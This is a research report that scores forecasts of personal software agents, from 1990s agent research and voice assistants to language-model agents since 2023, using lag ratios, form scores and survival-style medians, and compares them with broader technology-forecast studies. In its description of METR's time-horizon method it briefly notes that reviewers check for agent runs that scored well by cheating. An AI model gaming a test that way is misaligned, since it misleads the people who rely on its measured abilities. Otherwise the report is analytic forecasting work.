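A more successful passage in Re:signal's post describes asking, in five to ten years, where to go on holiday and getting an answer based on one's past trips and family. Chatbots that remembered details about their users could do this by about 2024. With a ten-year deadline, the ratio is 0.6, though the task is only giving advice and the post says only that this "could" happen.

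### The forecasts that counted devices

One could defend the forecasters by citing their predictions of smart speaker numbers. Harvard's *Alexa, Let's Go Shopping* cites experts who expected the number in use to grow from 100 million in 2018 to 225 million in 2020, and shipments suggest that it did. Deloitte's *Smart speakers* predicted sales of 164 million in 2019. The research firms Strategy Analytics and Canalys later estimated about 147 million and 125 million, so Deloitte's forecast was 12% or 31% too high, depending on the estimate. Skunkworks records a forecast by the consultancy Activate of 21.4 million speakers in the United States by 2020. That was too low, since more than 50 million American homes had an Echo, just one brand of speaker, by June 2021, according to RetailWire's *Can Alexa find a path to monetization?*.

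These forecasts were fairly accurate, and the method was simple. Analysts extended recent sales figures by a year or two, and manufacturers could boost sales by cutting prices or, as Amazon sometimes did, giving speakers away. A household also has to decide to get a speaker only once, whereas forecasts of routine use come true only if people change a habit and keep to the new one.

OC&C's report used the same data to forecast how many American households would own smart speakers and how much they would buy by voice. Fifty million homes is nearly 40% of American households, and including homes with only a Google or Apple speaker would raise the share. OC&C's 55% was therefore too high, but not absurdly so. Its forecast of voice purchases was wrong by a far larger factor.

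### The scores

Where the strict and loose form scores differ, the table shows both as strict / loose. The device forecasts have only a loose ratio because owning a speaker doesn't mean delegating tasks to it. Under strict scoring, the agents in Gartner's 40% forecast get half marks for the task and the method and none for the end of apps. Predictive keyboards and feeds get full marks for the method.

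| Forecast | Years allowed | Lag ratio, strict | Lag ratio, loose | Form score | Parts scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner 2014: assistants buy $2 billion of goods a year | 2 | at least 6 | about 1.5 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 2 |
| Ng 2014: half of searches by speech or image | 5 | at least 2.4 | at least 2.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gartner 2015: agents facilitate 40% of mobile interactions | 5 | at least 2.2 | 1 or less | 0.33 / 0.5 | 3 |
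| Gartner 2016: 30% of browsing sessions without a screen | 4 | at least 2.5 | at least 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gartner 2016, via TechCentral.ie: more talk with bots than with a spouse | 4 | at least 2.5 | at least 2.5 | none | 0 |
| Gartner 2016: 20% of smartphone interactions through assistants | 3 | at least 3.3 | at least 3.3 | none | 0 |
| Microsoft and Facebook 2016: bots replace apps | no date | none | none | 0.5 | 4 |
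| OC&C 2018: $40 billion of voice shopping in the United States | 4 | at least 2 | at least 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Re:signal 2018: personal holiday advice | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Activate, by 2017: 21.4 million speakers in the United States | about 3 | none | 1 or less | none | 0 |
| Experts cited by Harvard, 2018: 225 million speakers worldwide | 2 | none | 1 or less | none | 0 |

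## Forecasts for language-model agents since 2023

Unlike Siri and Alexa, which could carry out only the requests that engineers had prepared for, language-model agents have no fixed list of intents. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, forecasters again began promising that general assistants would arrive, often within a year. Lag ratios for these forecasts are calculated in months because whole years are too coarse for such short deadlines.

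### How the loop replaced the list of intents

Suppose somebody asks for an errand that was beyond Siri and Alexa, finding a later train and moving any lunch that clashes with it. A language-model agent works out the steps in its loop of actions and results:

1. The software that runs the agent gives the model the request and a short description of each tool it can use, such as a web browser and a calendar.
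2. The model requests a first action, for example a search for trains after one o'clock, and gets the result back as text.
3. The model chooses its next action in light of that result. If the 1:40 train overlaps with a lunch, it looks for another time for the lunch. If the railway's website rejects the date, the error message comes back as a result too, and the model tries something else.
4. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished, needs an answer from the owner, or reaches a limit on time or cost.

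Engineers still have to supply the tools, but an agent can use most online shops and booking sites with just a browser. The Softbot's designers had to describe each command to it in formal terms, whereas a language model can read the words on the page.

The ability to try again also lets an agent waste a lot of time, whereas Alexa would have reported a failure within seconds. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, describes ChatGPT agent spending 14 minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

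### Gates and Apple

Bill Gates described agents in 1995 without giving a firm date. In *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, published on November 9, 2023, he wrote that within five years people would no longer need different apps for different tasks. They would tell a device what they wanted in everyday language, and it would respond with "a rich understanding of your life".

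Gates's five-year deadline, which falls in 2028, applies to this change in how people use software. He also promised that anyone online would be able to have an assistant, but said only that this would happen "in the near future". Fortune (2023) summarized the whole forecast as "less than a decade". Some people already have free agents, but only in a few countries, so on the strict reading the forecast is still open, with a minimum ratio of 0.6. On the loose reading it came true early, because free chatbots that remember details about their users are available in most of the world.

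Gates gets full marks for the task and the interface. He gets half marks for the method because an agent has access only to the information in the accounts its owner has connected. He also gets half marks for the business arrangement because agents such as Dots work through other companies' apps instead of replacing them. His form score so far is 0.75.

Apple made a more specific promise in June 2024, when it announced a version of Siri that would draw on its owner's messages, mail and calendar and take actions inside apps. Someone could ask for the podcast a friend had recommended without remembering whether the recommendation came in a text or an email. Apple said the features would arrive over the following year. In March 2025 it admitted that they would take longer than expected and withdrew an advertisement that showed them. Apple's head of software later said that an early version had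 worked, but not reliably enough to release.

The rebuilt Siri reached the public in 2026, about two years after the announcement. Apple had predicted one year, so the lag ratio is about 2. Few forecasters have had as much control over the outcome as Apple, which makes the phone, the operating system and many of the apps, and already had a working version when it set the date. The form score is 0.83. The business arrangement gets half marks because Apple had planned to use its own models but ended up relying on Google's.

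### The year of the agent

NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reports Sam Altman's forecast, in a blog post from early January 2025, that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also wrote that they would "materially change the output of companies". Newport collects similar claims from the same weeks. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said that in 2025 ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world for people, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, announced a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said at a trade show that the age of agents had arrived and that IT departments would become the human resources departments of agents.

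All four men ran or worked for companies that sold agents or the chips they run on. Benioff and Huang gave no checkable event or date, so their forecasts get no timing score.

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, met the loose reading of Weil's forecast because it could fill out forms and find a hotel. The strict reading requires an agent to book the room too, but ChatGPT agent's users had to complete the checkout themselves. Muse completed that step in September 2026, 20 months after the forecast. Weil had allowed 12 months, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is about 1.7.

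Altman's forecast is harder to judge because the words "may" and "first" make it so loose. Newport, writing in January 2026, concluded that none of it had happened and that nobody had produced an equivalent of the coding agents for other kinds of work. He was largely right about other work, but he dated the rise of the coding agents to before 2025. OpenAI's Codex agent and Anthropic's Claude Code both came out during 2025, and by early September Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year. If the forecast is read loosely, agents did join one part of the workforce in 2025.

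It was less clear that agents had changed what companies produced. A randomized trial of early-2025 coding tools by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that open-source programmers took longer when allowed to use them. Anthropic's technical staff later estimated in a survey that AI doubled their coding speed. Firmer evidence came in late 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. In November, a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If those two companies are enough, Altman's strict ratio is also about 1.7. However, both companies make agents, so they are the most likely places for such a change and poor evidence about the rest of the economy.

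Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, told Newport that the technology would never deliver on these promises, and said that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". His forecast was too strong, since agents based on language models were ordering groceries less than a year later. However, nobody has published good figures on how often they get an order wrong.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, took a position between Marcus and the executives. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, he complained of "overpredictions going on in the industry" and said the period would be better described as the decade of the agent. The phrase suggests a deadline of about 2035 but does not specify what should have happened by then, so this report cannot assign it a ratio. A decade is also long enough for almost any outcome to look like a success. Still, his comment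 was a sensible warning to anyone planning around the claims for 2025.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI. Its main events take place in 2027 and later, but its first chapters cover personal assistants in 2025. It described mid-2025 advertisements for agents that could order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, and that would check with their owners before buying anything. It predicted that these agents would "struggle to get widespread usage" and that social media would fill with stories of hilariously bungled tasks.

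AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged AI 2027's passage on personal assistants correct. Its evidence is ChatGPT agent, whose launch page showed it booking a trip. Part of the prediction was easy, since OpenAI had released Operator, an earlier agent of the same kind, in January 2025. The prediction of low usage was more impressive because it contradicted what companies selling agents were saying. The forecast gets a form score of 0.75, with full marks for the interface and half for the task, since users had to go through the checkout themselves and not merely confirm.

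The numerical forecasts came out later than expected. AI Futures Project calculated a "pace of progress" for each, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The overall result was about 0.65. A pace is roughly the inverse of a lag ratio, so this corresponds to

**1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.5**

which is far better than the strict ratios for most older forecasts. The result depends on how one averages. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, and the group did not want those to dominate.

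Two of the predictions in *AI 2027* were scores on tests of agents. The first was 65% by mid-2025 on OSWorld, which consists of ordinary computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet. Anthropic's models reached about 61% in September and passed 65% in November. If "mid-2025" lasts through August, the ratio of actual to predicted time is about 1.6. The second prediction was a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. The best score rose only to 74.5% by then, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. It was 81% at the end of the year, so the ratio is above 1.8.

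Grading a forecast this early is good practice, and the group published its calculations. However, a graph it had released with the scenario plotted the length of coding tasks incorrectly. Progress was at 0.66 of the pace shown in that graph, but 1.04 of the pace the group's model actually implied. The lower figure is fairer to readers, because they could see only the graph in April 2025.

### METR's time horizons

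That graph used a measure from METR that is now the usual one for forecasts about agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it as the "50%-task-completion time horizon". It measures how hard a task is by how long a person needs to do it.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on its tasks. For most tasks, the difficulty is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An agent then tries each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers also check for runs in which the agent got a good score by cheating. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, which can be written as

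**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)**

where t is the time a person takes, h is the agent's time horizon, and b is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The horizon says nothing about how long the agent itself works, which is usually a good deal less.

An agent with a two-hour horizon is more reliable on some two-hour tasks than on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

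The time horizons METR measured rose quickly over the following year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in late 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its collection had too few tasks that the best models could not do. METR (2026) had already described this problem in January, when it released an enlarged collection.

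Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added harder tasks in their update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing an article in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The two figures are fairly consistent, since going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, or about 11 months at that rate.

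The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timed professionals were systematically faster or slower than typical ones by as much as they differed from one another. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

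Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. A jump from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Anyone who extrapolated from the early part of the curve was relying partly on progress that was easier to make.

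### Why a week of coding is not a week of errands

People often cite METR's graph as a sign that models will soon replace office workers in general, which Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes. The graph is also a poor guide to how well agents can run errands.

Agents had not mastered shopping by August 2025, but the length of the task was not the obstacle. Ordering shoes takes a person perhaps 15 minutes, and GPT-5's time horizon that month was nine times as long, yet the agent OpenAI was selling that summer could get stuck on a drop-down menu.

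Errands also need a success rate far above 50%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short. As a rough illustration, if b is 1 in the formula, an agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on ten-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

METR's tasks also differ from the errands a personal agent would run. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can check most of the results, whereas an errand depends on other companies' websites and on preferences the owner may never have put into words. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

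The November update tested some of this directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Designing a test is very different from booking a dentist appointment, but both involve judging what another person would find acceptable.

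*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of the length of task that models can complete with data on the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google actually delegate. For the best models of September 1, it gives a benchmark estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

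The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability instead of using METR's own results, and because staff may delegate some tasks that nobody could complete. When he compared the same models in both settings, the gap was smaller, at 33 times for OpenAI's models and 41 times for Google's. Even if it were only five times, someone who read METR's graph as a description of ordinary work would be badly misled. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

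### Coding agents and the forecasts that were too low

Coding agents did much better than shopping agents, and they met or beat several forecasts, most clearly those about revenue. *AI 2027* predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach a rate of $18 billion a year in 2025, and it reached about $20 billion. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI helped to review, participants underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, but they overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when the actual score was 81%. Customers evidently found coding agents worth paying for even though the agents performed below expectations on that test.

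In autumn 2025, OpenAI also set itself the goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and it declared the goal met that month. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but the definition did not include a success rate. In November, OpenAI reported that agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The forecast was on time by OpenAI's own measure. A stricter judge could reasonably disagree because agents failed to finish more than half of these tasks, though sometimes doing three days' work in an hour might make up for that.

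The best-documented overly cautious forecast is by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR. On January 14, 2026, she predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours. She set her median at 24 hours in case the trend was speeding up, and gave a 20% chance that the figure would exceed 40 hours.

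Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's collection then had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

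The figure of about 40 hours, or one working week, falls between Cotra's two forecasts. Her January median was too low by a factor of about 1.7, and her March guess looks too high by a factor of at least 2.5, unless a much stronger model appears in December. These measurements are rough, but they are a reason for caution about such forecasts. Even Cotra, who follows the subject full time and publishes her mistakes, seems to have replaced an underestimate with a larger overestimate.

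The forecasts that turned out too low were about coding and revenue. Nobody appears to have underestimated agents that run consumer errands. Forecasts about agents that shop, book and organize have either missed their dates or not yet come due, except for the forecast in *AI 2027* that few people would use them.

### The scores

Form scores are strict / loose where the two differ.

| Forecast | Time allowed | Lag ratio, strict | Lag ratio, loose | Form score | Parts scored | Status in December 2026 |
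|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates 2023: one assistant instead of many apps | 5 years | at least 0.6 | 1 or less | 0.75 | 4 | Running to 2028 on the strict reading |
| Apple 2024: Siri that uses personal context | 1 year | about 2 | about 2 | 0.83 | 3 | Late |
| Altman 2025: agents join the workforce and change output | 1 year | about 1.7 | 1 or less | none | 0 | Late on the strict reading |
| Weil 2025: ChatGPT does things in the real world | 1 year | about 1.7 | 1 or less | 1 / 0.5 | 1 | Late on the strict reading |
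| *AI 2027*: personal assistants on sale but little used | 5 months | 1 or less | 1 or less | 0.75 | 2 | Met |
| *AI 2027*: 65% on OSWorld | 5 months | about 1.6 | about 1.6 | none | 0 | Late |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | 5 months | above 1.8 | above 1.8 | none | 0 | Late |
| *AI 2027*: all numerical forecasts for 2025, by its authors' grading | up to 9 months | about 1.5 | about 1.5 | none | 0 | Behind pace |
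| Karpathy 2025: the decade of the agent | about 10 years | none | none | none | 0 | Running, with no checkable event |
| OpenAI 2025: automated research intern | about 1 year | disputable | 1 or less | none | 0 | Met by OpenAI's own measure |
| Cotra, January 2026: 24-hour time horizon | 1 year | 1 or less | 1 or less | none | 0 | Met early |
| Cotra, March 2026: time horizon above 100 hours | 10 months | none yet | none yet | none | 0 | Running to the end of December, probably too high |

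## What the scores add up to

The five score tables have 54 rows, 37 of which can be counted together on the strict reading. Of the 36 forecasts whose deadlines have passed, five came true on time.

The other 17 rows don't belong in the count. Nine are undated visions, which have only a form score. Ovum's market projection and Karpathy's decade of the agent contain no claim that can be checked. Two forecasts of smart speaker numbers have no strict ratio. Two more rows would cause double counting, because Gartner's line about bots and spouses overlaps with its forecast about screenless browsing, and the overall grade for *AI 2027* includes the two test scores in the same table. The last two rows cover OpenAI's research intern, where the strict verdict is disputable, and Cotra's second guess, which runs to the end of December.

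| Forecasts | On time | Late | Unresolved | Not yet due | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and writers, 1990s | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Companies and analysts, 1990s | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Semantic Web and agent research, 2000s | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Voice assistants and chatbots, 2011–2022 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Language-model agents, since 2023 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 5 | 14 | 17 | 1 | 37 |

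Excluding Gates's forecast for 2028, 5 of the 36 predictions (14%) were on time, 14 (39%) were late, and 17 (47%) are unresolved. The five successes are Etzioni and Weld's search broker, the opening of AT&T's network, Re:signal's holiday adviser, Cotra's 24-hour time horizon, and the personal assistants in *AI 2027*. Only the last is about agents that run errands, and *AI 2027* predicted that few people would use them.

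None of the 37 forecasts counts as wrong in direction, but that is largely a result of the scoring, since an unresolved forecast can still come true. The clear reversals are among the statements without a deadline, such as Negroponte's about browsing and Shneiderman's about conversation. Some of the 17 unresolved forecasts may also turn out to be wrong in direction. For example, people may never want to do 30% of their browsing by voice.

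### A median with half the cases open

Eighteen of the forecasts that came true have a known lag ratio, and their median is 2.1. This figure makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were because it leaves out their worst failures, the forecasts that did not come true.

Another simple method is to assume that every unresolved event happened today, which turns each minimum into a final ratio. The median of all 37 ratios is then 2.5. The true median can't be lower, but it could be much higher.

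Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some of its patients still alive. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier survival estimate, keeps each case in the calculation for as long as its outcome is known and then removes it. Applied to forecasts, it goes up the scale of lag ratios, and each time one or more forecasts come true it calculates

**share still unmet = previous share × (1 − forecasts that came true ÷ forecasts still in the pool)**

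The median is the ratio at which the share first falls to half or below. Here are seven of the scored forecasts, three of them unresolved:

| Lag ratio | Forecast | In the pool | What happens | Share still unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Etzioni and Weld: information brokers | 7 | Comes true | 6/7 = 86% |
| 2.3 | Downes: agents on the desktop | 6 | Comes true | 86% × 5/6 = 71% |
| at least 2.7 | Kurzweil: routine transactions | 5 | Leaves the pool | 71% |
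| 4 | AgentLink panel: mainstream use | 4 | Comes true | 71% × 3/4 = 54% |
| at least 5 | Hendler: ontologies everywhere | 3 | Leaves the pool | 54% |
| 6 | Nwana: restricted buying | 2 | Comes true | 54% × 1/2 = 27% |
| at least 6.2 | Janca: agents find products | 1 | Leaves the pool | 27% |

The median for these seven is 6. Without the three unresolved forecasts, it would be about 3.2, halfway between 2.3 and 4. Kurzweil's forecast never counts as a success or a failure, but keeping it in the pool reduces the weight of each success.

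The same calculation on all 37 forecasts gives a median of 6.5. That means a forecaster who allowed two years would typically have needed 13. (The SWE-bench score in *AI 2027* was late by an unknown amount, so it leaves the pool at its minimum of 1.8.)

The median of 6.5 is fragile, because the share still unmet at that point is 49.5%, just under half. The five tables omit the 1995 forecast that a quarter of users would let an agent anticipate, choose and buy. Adding it, with its minimum of 3.1, would raise the median to 9.7. A conventional 95% range runs from 4 to 15, and even that assumes the forecasts are independent, which they aren't.

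The method also assumes that forecasts leaving the pool early would have turned out like those that stayed. That is doubtful here, because the pool at high ratios consists mainly of forecasts with short deadlines. A ten-year forecast from 1999, for example, can't have reached a ratio of 6 by 2026. For the six forecasts that allowed ten years or more, the survival median is about 2.3. The 6.5 is best read as a figure for people who promised agents within about five years, and the 2.5 as a lower bound for the whole collection.

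### Products arrived, habits did not

| Split by | Group | On time | Late | Unresolved | Not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Demonstration | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | Product | 4 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| | Routine use | 0 | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Forecaster | Researchers and writers | 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| | Companies and executives | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| | Market analysts and their panels | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| | Specialist forecasters | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
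| Time allowed | Up to 1 year | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| | 2 to 5 years | 1 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| | 6 years or more | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The split by event is by far the sharpest. Of the 17 products that people forecast, 14 now exist. Of the 16 forecasts of routine use that have fallen due, none came true on time and 14 are still unmet. The two that came true late, the AgentLink panel's and Altman's, concern software developers and AI companies, not people with errands. (Luck and colleagues' forecast of information agents in "wide use" counts as a product here, because it named no share of users and its date is the year in which the public could first get one.)

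Wise (1976) found a similar pattern in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, which compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself.

The market analysts' record looks very poor, since none of the 11 things they forecast has arrived. But 10 of those forecasts were about shares of users, opinions or spending, while researchers mostly forecast products. If the two groups had swapped subjects, the analysts might well have had the better record. In Wise's sample, expertise in the particular field made no difference to accuracy.

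Forecasters who allowed a year or less did best, partly because most of them were writing after 2023, when the technology was nearly ready. But AT&T, which allowed less than a year for its buying agents in 1994, has the worst ratio of all, at 32. At least 12 of the 14 late forecasts came true in 2025 or 2026, whatever their original deadlines, so a count at the end of 2024 would have shown nearly all of them as unresolved.

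People who wrote about agents predicted what agents would eventually do fairly well, and much better than they predicted when. Of the 17 forecasts that have a form score and missed their dates by a factor of two or more, 11 score 0.75 or higher on the strict reading. Hermans's software librarian took 14.5 times as long as predicted, yet the forecast scores 1. However, seven of the 11 described only the task, which makes a high score easy to get. The nine undated visions, most of which described three or four parts, average 0.65.

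### How much depends on the readings

On the loose reading, 25 of the 39 forecasts came true on time, 8 were late and 6 are unresolved. The share on time rises from 14% to 64%, and the median lag ratio falls to 1 or less. This count excludes one of Janca's forecasts, because its loose ratio is unknown, and adds the two forecasts of smart speaker numbers and the one about OpenAI's research intern.

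With a gap that wide, the 19 forecasts that get the same verdict on both readings are a safer guide, because their verdicts don't depend on what one calls an agent. Five were on time, and 14, or about three-quarters, were late or are still unmet. The typical lag ratio for this group is about 2 or more on either reading.

The sample is small, and its 37 forecasts are not all independent. They come from about 20 people and organizations, and Janca's panel, Gartner and AgentLink made 14 of them. Hermans built partly on Janca, and Gartner took up the idea of bots from Microsoft and Facebook. The sample is also not random, and somebody searching the same archives again would compile a somewhat different list.

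The totals also depend on individual scoring judgments. Altman's forecast would be unresolved instead of late if it required a change in the output of ordinary companies. AT&T's network would count as a few days late if it had to open before the last day of summer, which would leave only four of 36 forecasts on time.

### Other technology forecasts

Richard Albright's review of the 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener listed in 1967 is a useful comparison because it covers the whole list, including computing. Eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and a forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, puts the pass rate at about 45%. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best forecasts and human hibernation among the worst.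 The judges agreed least on vaguely worded forecasts such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Muehlhauser considers Kahn and Wiener hugely overconfident because they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. But accuracy varied greatly by field. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, according to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*

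A larger 2012 study by Carie Mullins and colleagues for the American defense department began with 300 documents and 2,279 forecasts, of which they could check 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts that extended numerical trends did best on timing, while experts did best at predicting which events would happen at all. Forecasts about agents show the same split between predicting what will happen and predicting when.

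The 2018 follow-up covered only forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins extracted 769 of them from 16 documents and could check 435. A forecast succeeded if its timing was off by no more than 30% of its length, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded. The success rate was 37% for technology forecasts and 16% for forecasts from expert panels. The expert-panel rate was below the 21% that Mullins calculated for random guesses, but the difference was not statistically significant.

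Mullins also concluded that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too late as too early, but the timing errors cover only the 236 events that happened, out of 423 in the statistical analysis. Leaving out the other 187 is the same omission that lowers the median for agents from 6.5 to 2.1. If the conclusion held despite this omission, agents would be very unusual, since nearly all the errors about them were in one direction.

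Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, also faulted it for treating nearly every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the study recorded a 13-year error.

Military forecasts have scored much better. In the 1990s several authors described the weapons and equipment of 2020, and Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, judged their overall accuracy quite high. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, put accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast. One possible reason is that armed forces, unlike buyers of personal agents, decide what to buy decades ahead. Kott wrote in War on the Rocks that a major American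 programme commonly takes about two decades from concept to first use, so a well-informed author in 1995 could know a good deal about what would be in service in 2020.

Ray Kurzweil's record shows how much a score depends on the scorer. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes how Stuart Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements, which nine volunteers judged in random order. They rated about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. In a later round on the predictions for 2019, 52% of the volunteers' judgments were "false", and false and weakly false judgments together outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, calls this record something between mediocre and fine. Luu, working from a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, scored him at 7%.

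Karnofsky's own evidence is a study he commissioned of predictions in three science fiction writers' non-fiction. Excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, Isaac Asimov was right 44% of the time, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. Luu objects that a near miss is still a miss, that many "correct" predictions were too vague to be proved wrong, and that Karnofsky rounds up at each step. Counting every ambiguous case and near miss as wrong lowers the figures only moderately, to 35%, 40% and 28%. Vagueness is a more serious problem, because most of the predictions had no date and the researchers filled in an average one.

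Scoring errors go both ways, however. Heinlein said in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than in 50 years, and people were in orbit 12 years later. A reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that it marks this prediction as incorrect.

Karnofsky and Luu partly answer different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make non-obvious predictions about the distant future that turn out right, and they clearly can. Luu asks whether a reader could have relied on what those people wrote. Luu's question is the better one for somebody deciding when to build a product or hire staff, and its answer depends heavily on whether the predictions got their dates right.

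### Whether agents did worse

Forecasts about agents were less accurate on timing than technology forecasts in general. By Mullins's 30% rule, at most 5 of 36 (14%) were right on the strict reading, compared with 37% of the general forecasts. Expert panels had a rate close to that of the agent forecasts, at 16%, but they were looking at least ten years ahead. Most of the agent forecasts allowed five years or less, which should have made them easier.

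The difference is smaller if we ignore deadlines and judge only content. Kahn and Wiener gave their list 33 years, and the agent forecasts of the 1990s have now had between 27 and 32. On the strict reading, 9 of those 16 agent forecasts (56%) have come true, up from 3 at the end of 2024. That rate is somewhat better than the one for Kahn and Wiener's whole list and well below the 80% for computers and communication.

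## Why the forecasts went wrong

The forecasters mostly named tasks that software can now do, but the products came late and few people use them regularly. Forecasters set their product dates too early when they took a laboratory demonstration for a nearly finished product, or expected everyone else to put their data in order first. They overestimated use when they overlooked the interests of shops, the effort of checking an agent's work, and easier ways to get an errand done. Loose labels and commercial interests made these mistakes harder to notice. The sceptics made a different mistake.

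### Taking a demonstration for a product

In 1999, after five years of heavy publicity for agents, Nwana and Ndumu worked through what an agent would need in order to arrange a trip from a town outside London to a city on the American East Coast. The traveller's agent would deal with programs representing railways, airlines, hotels and car-hire firms, and six things would have to work:

1. Discovery: the agent has to find out which services exist and where. In practice somebody kept a directory by hand, and the agent could use only what was in it.
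2. Communication: the agent and the airline's program need a common way of writing messages. The internet could carry the messages, but the two leading languages for them were vague.
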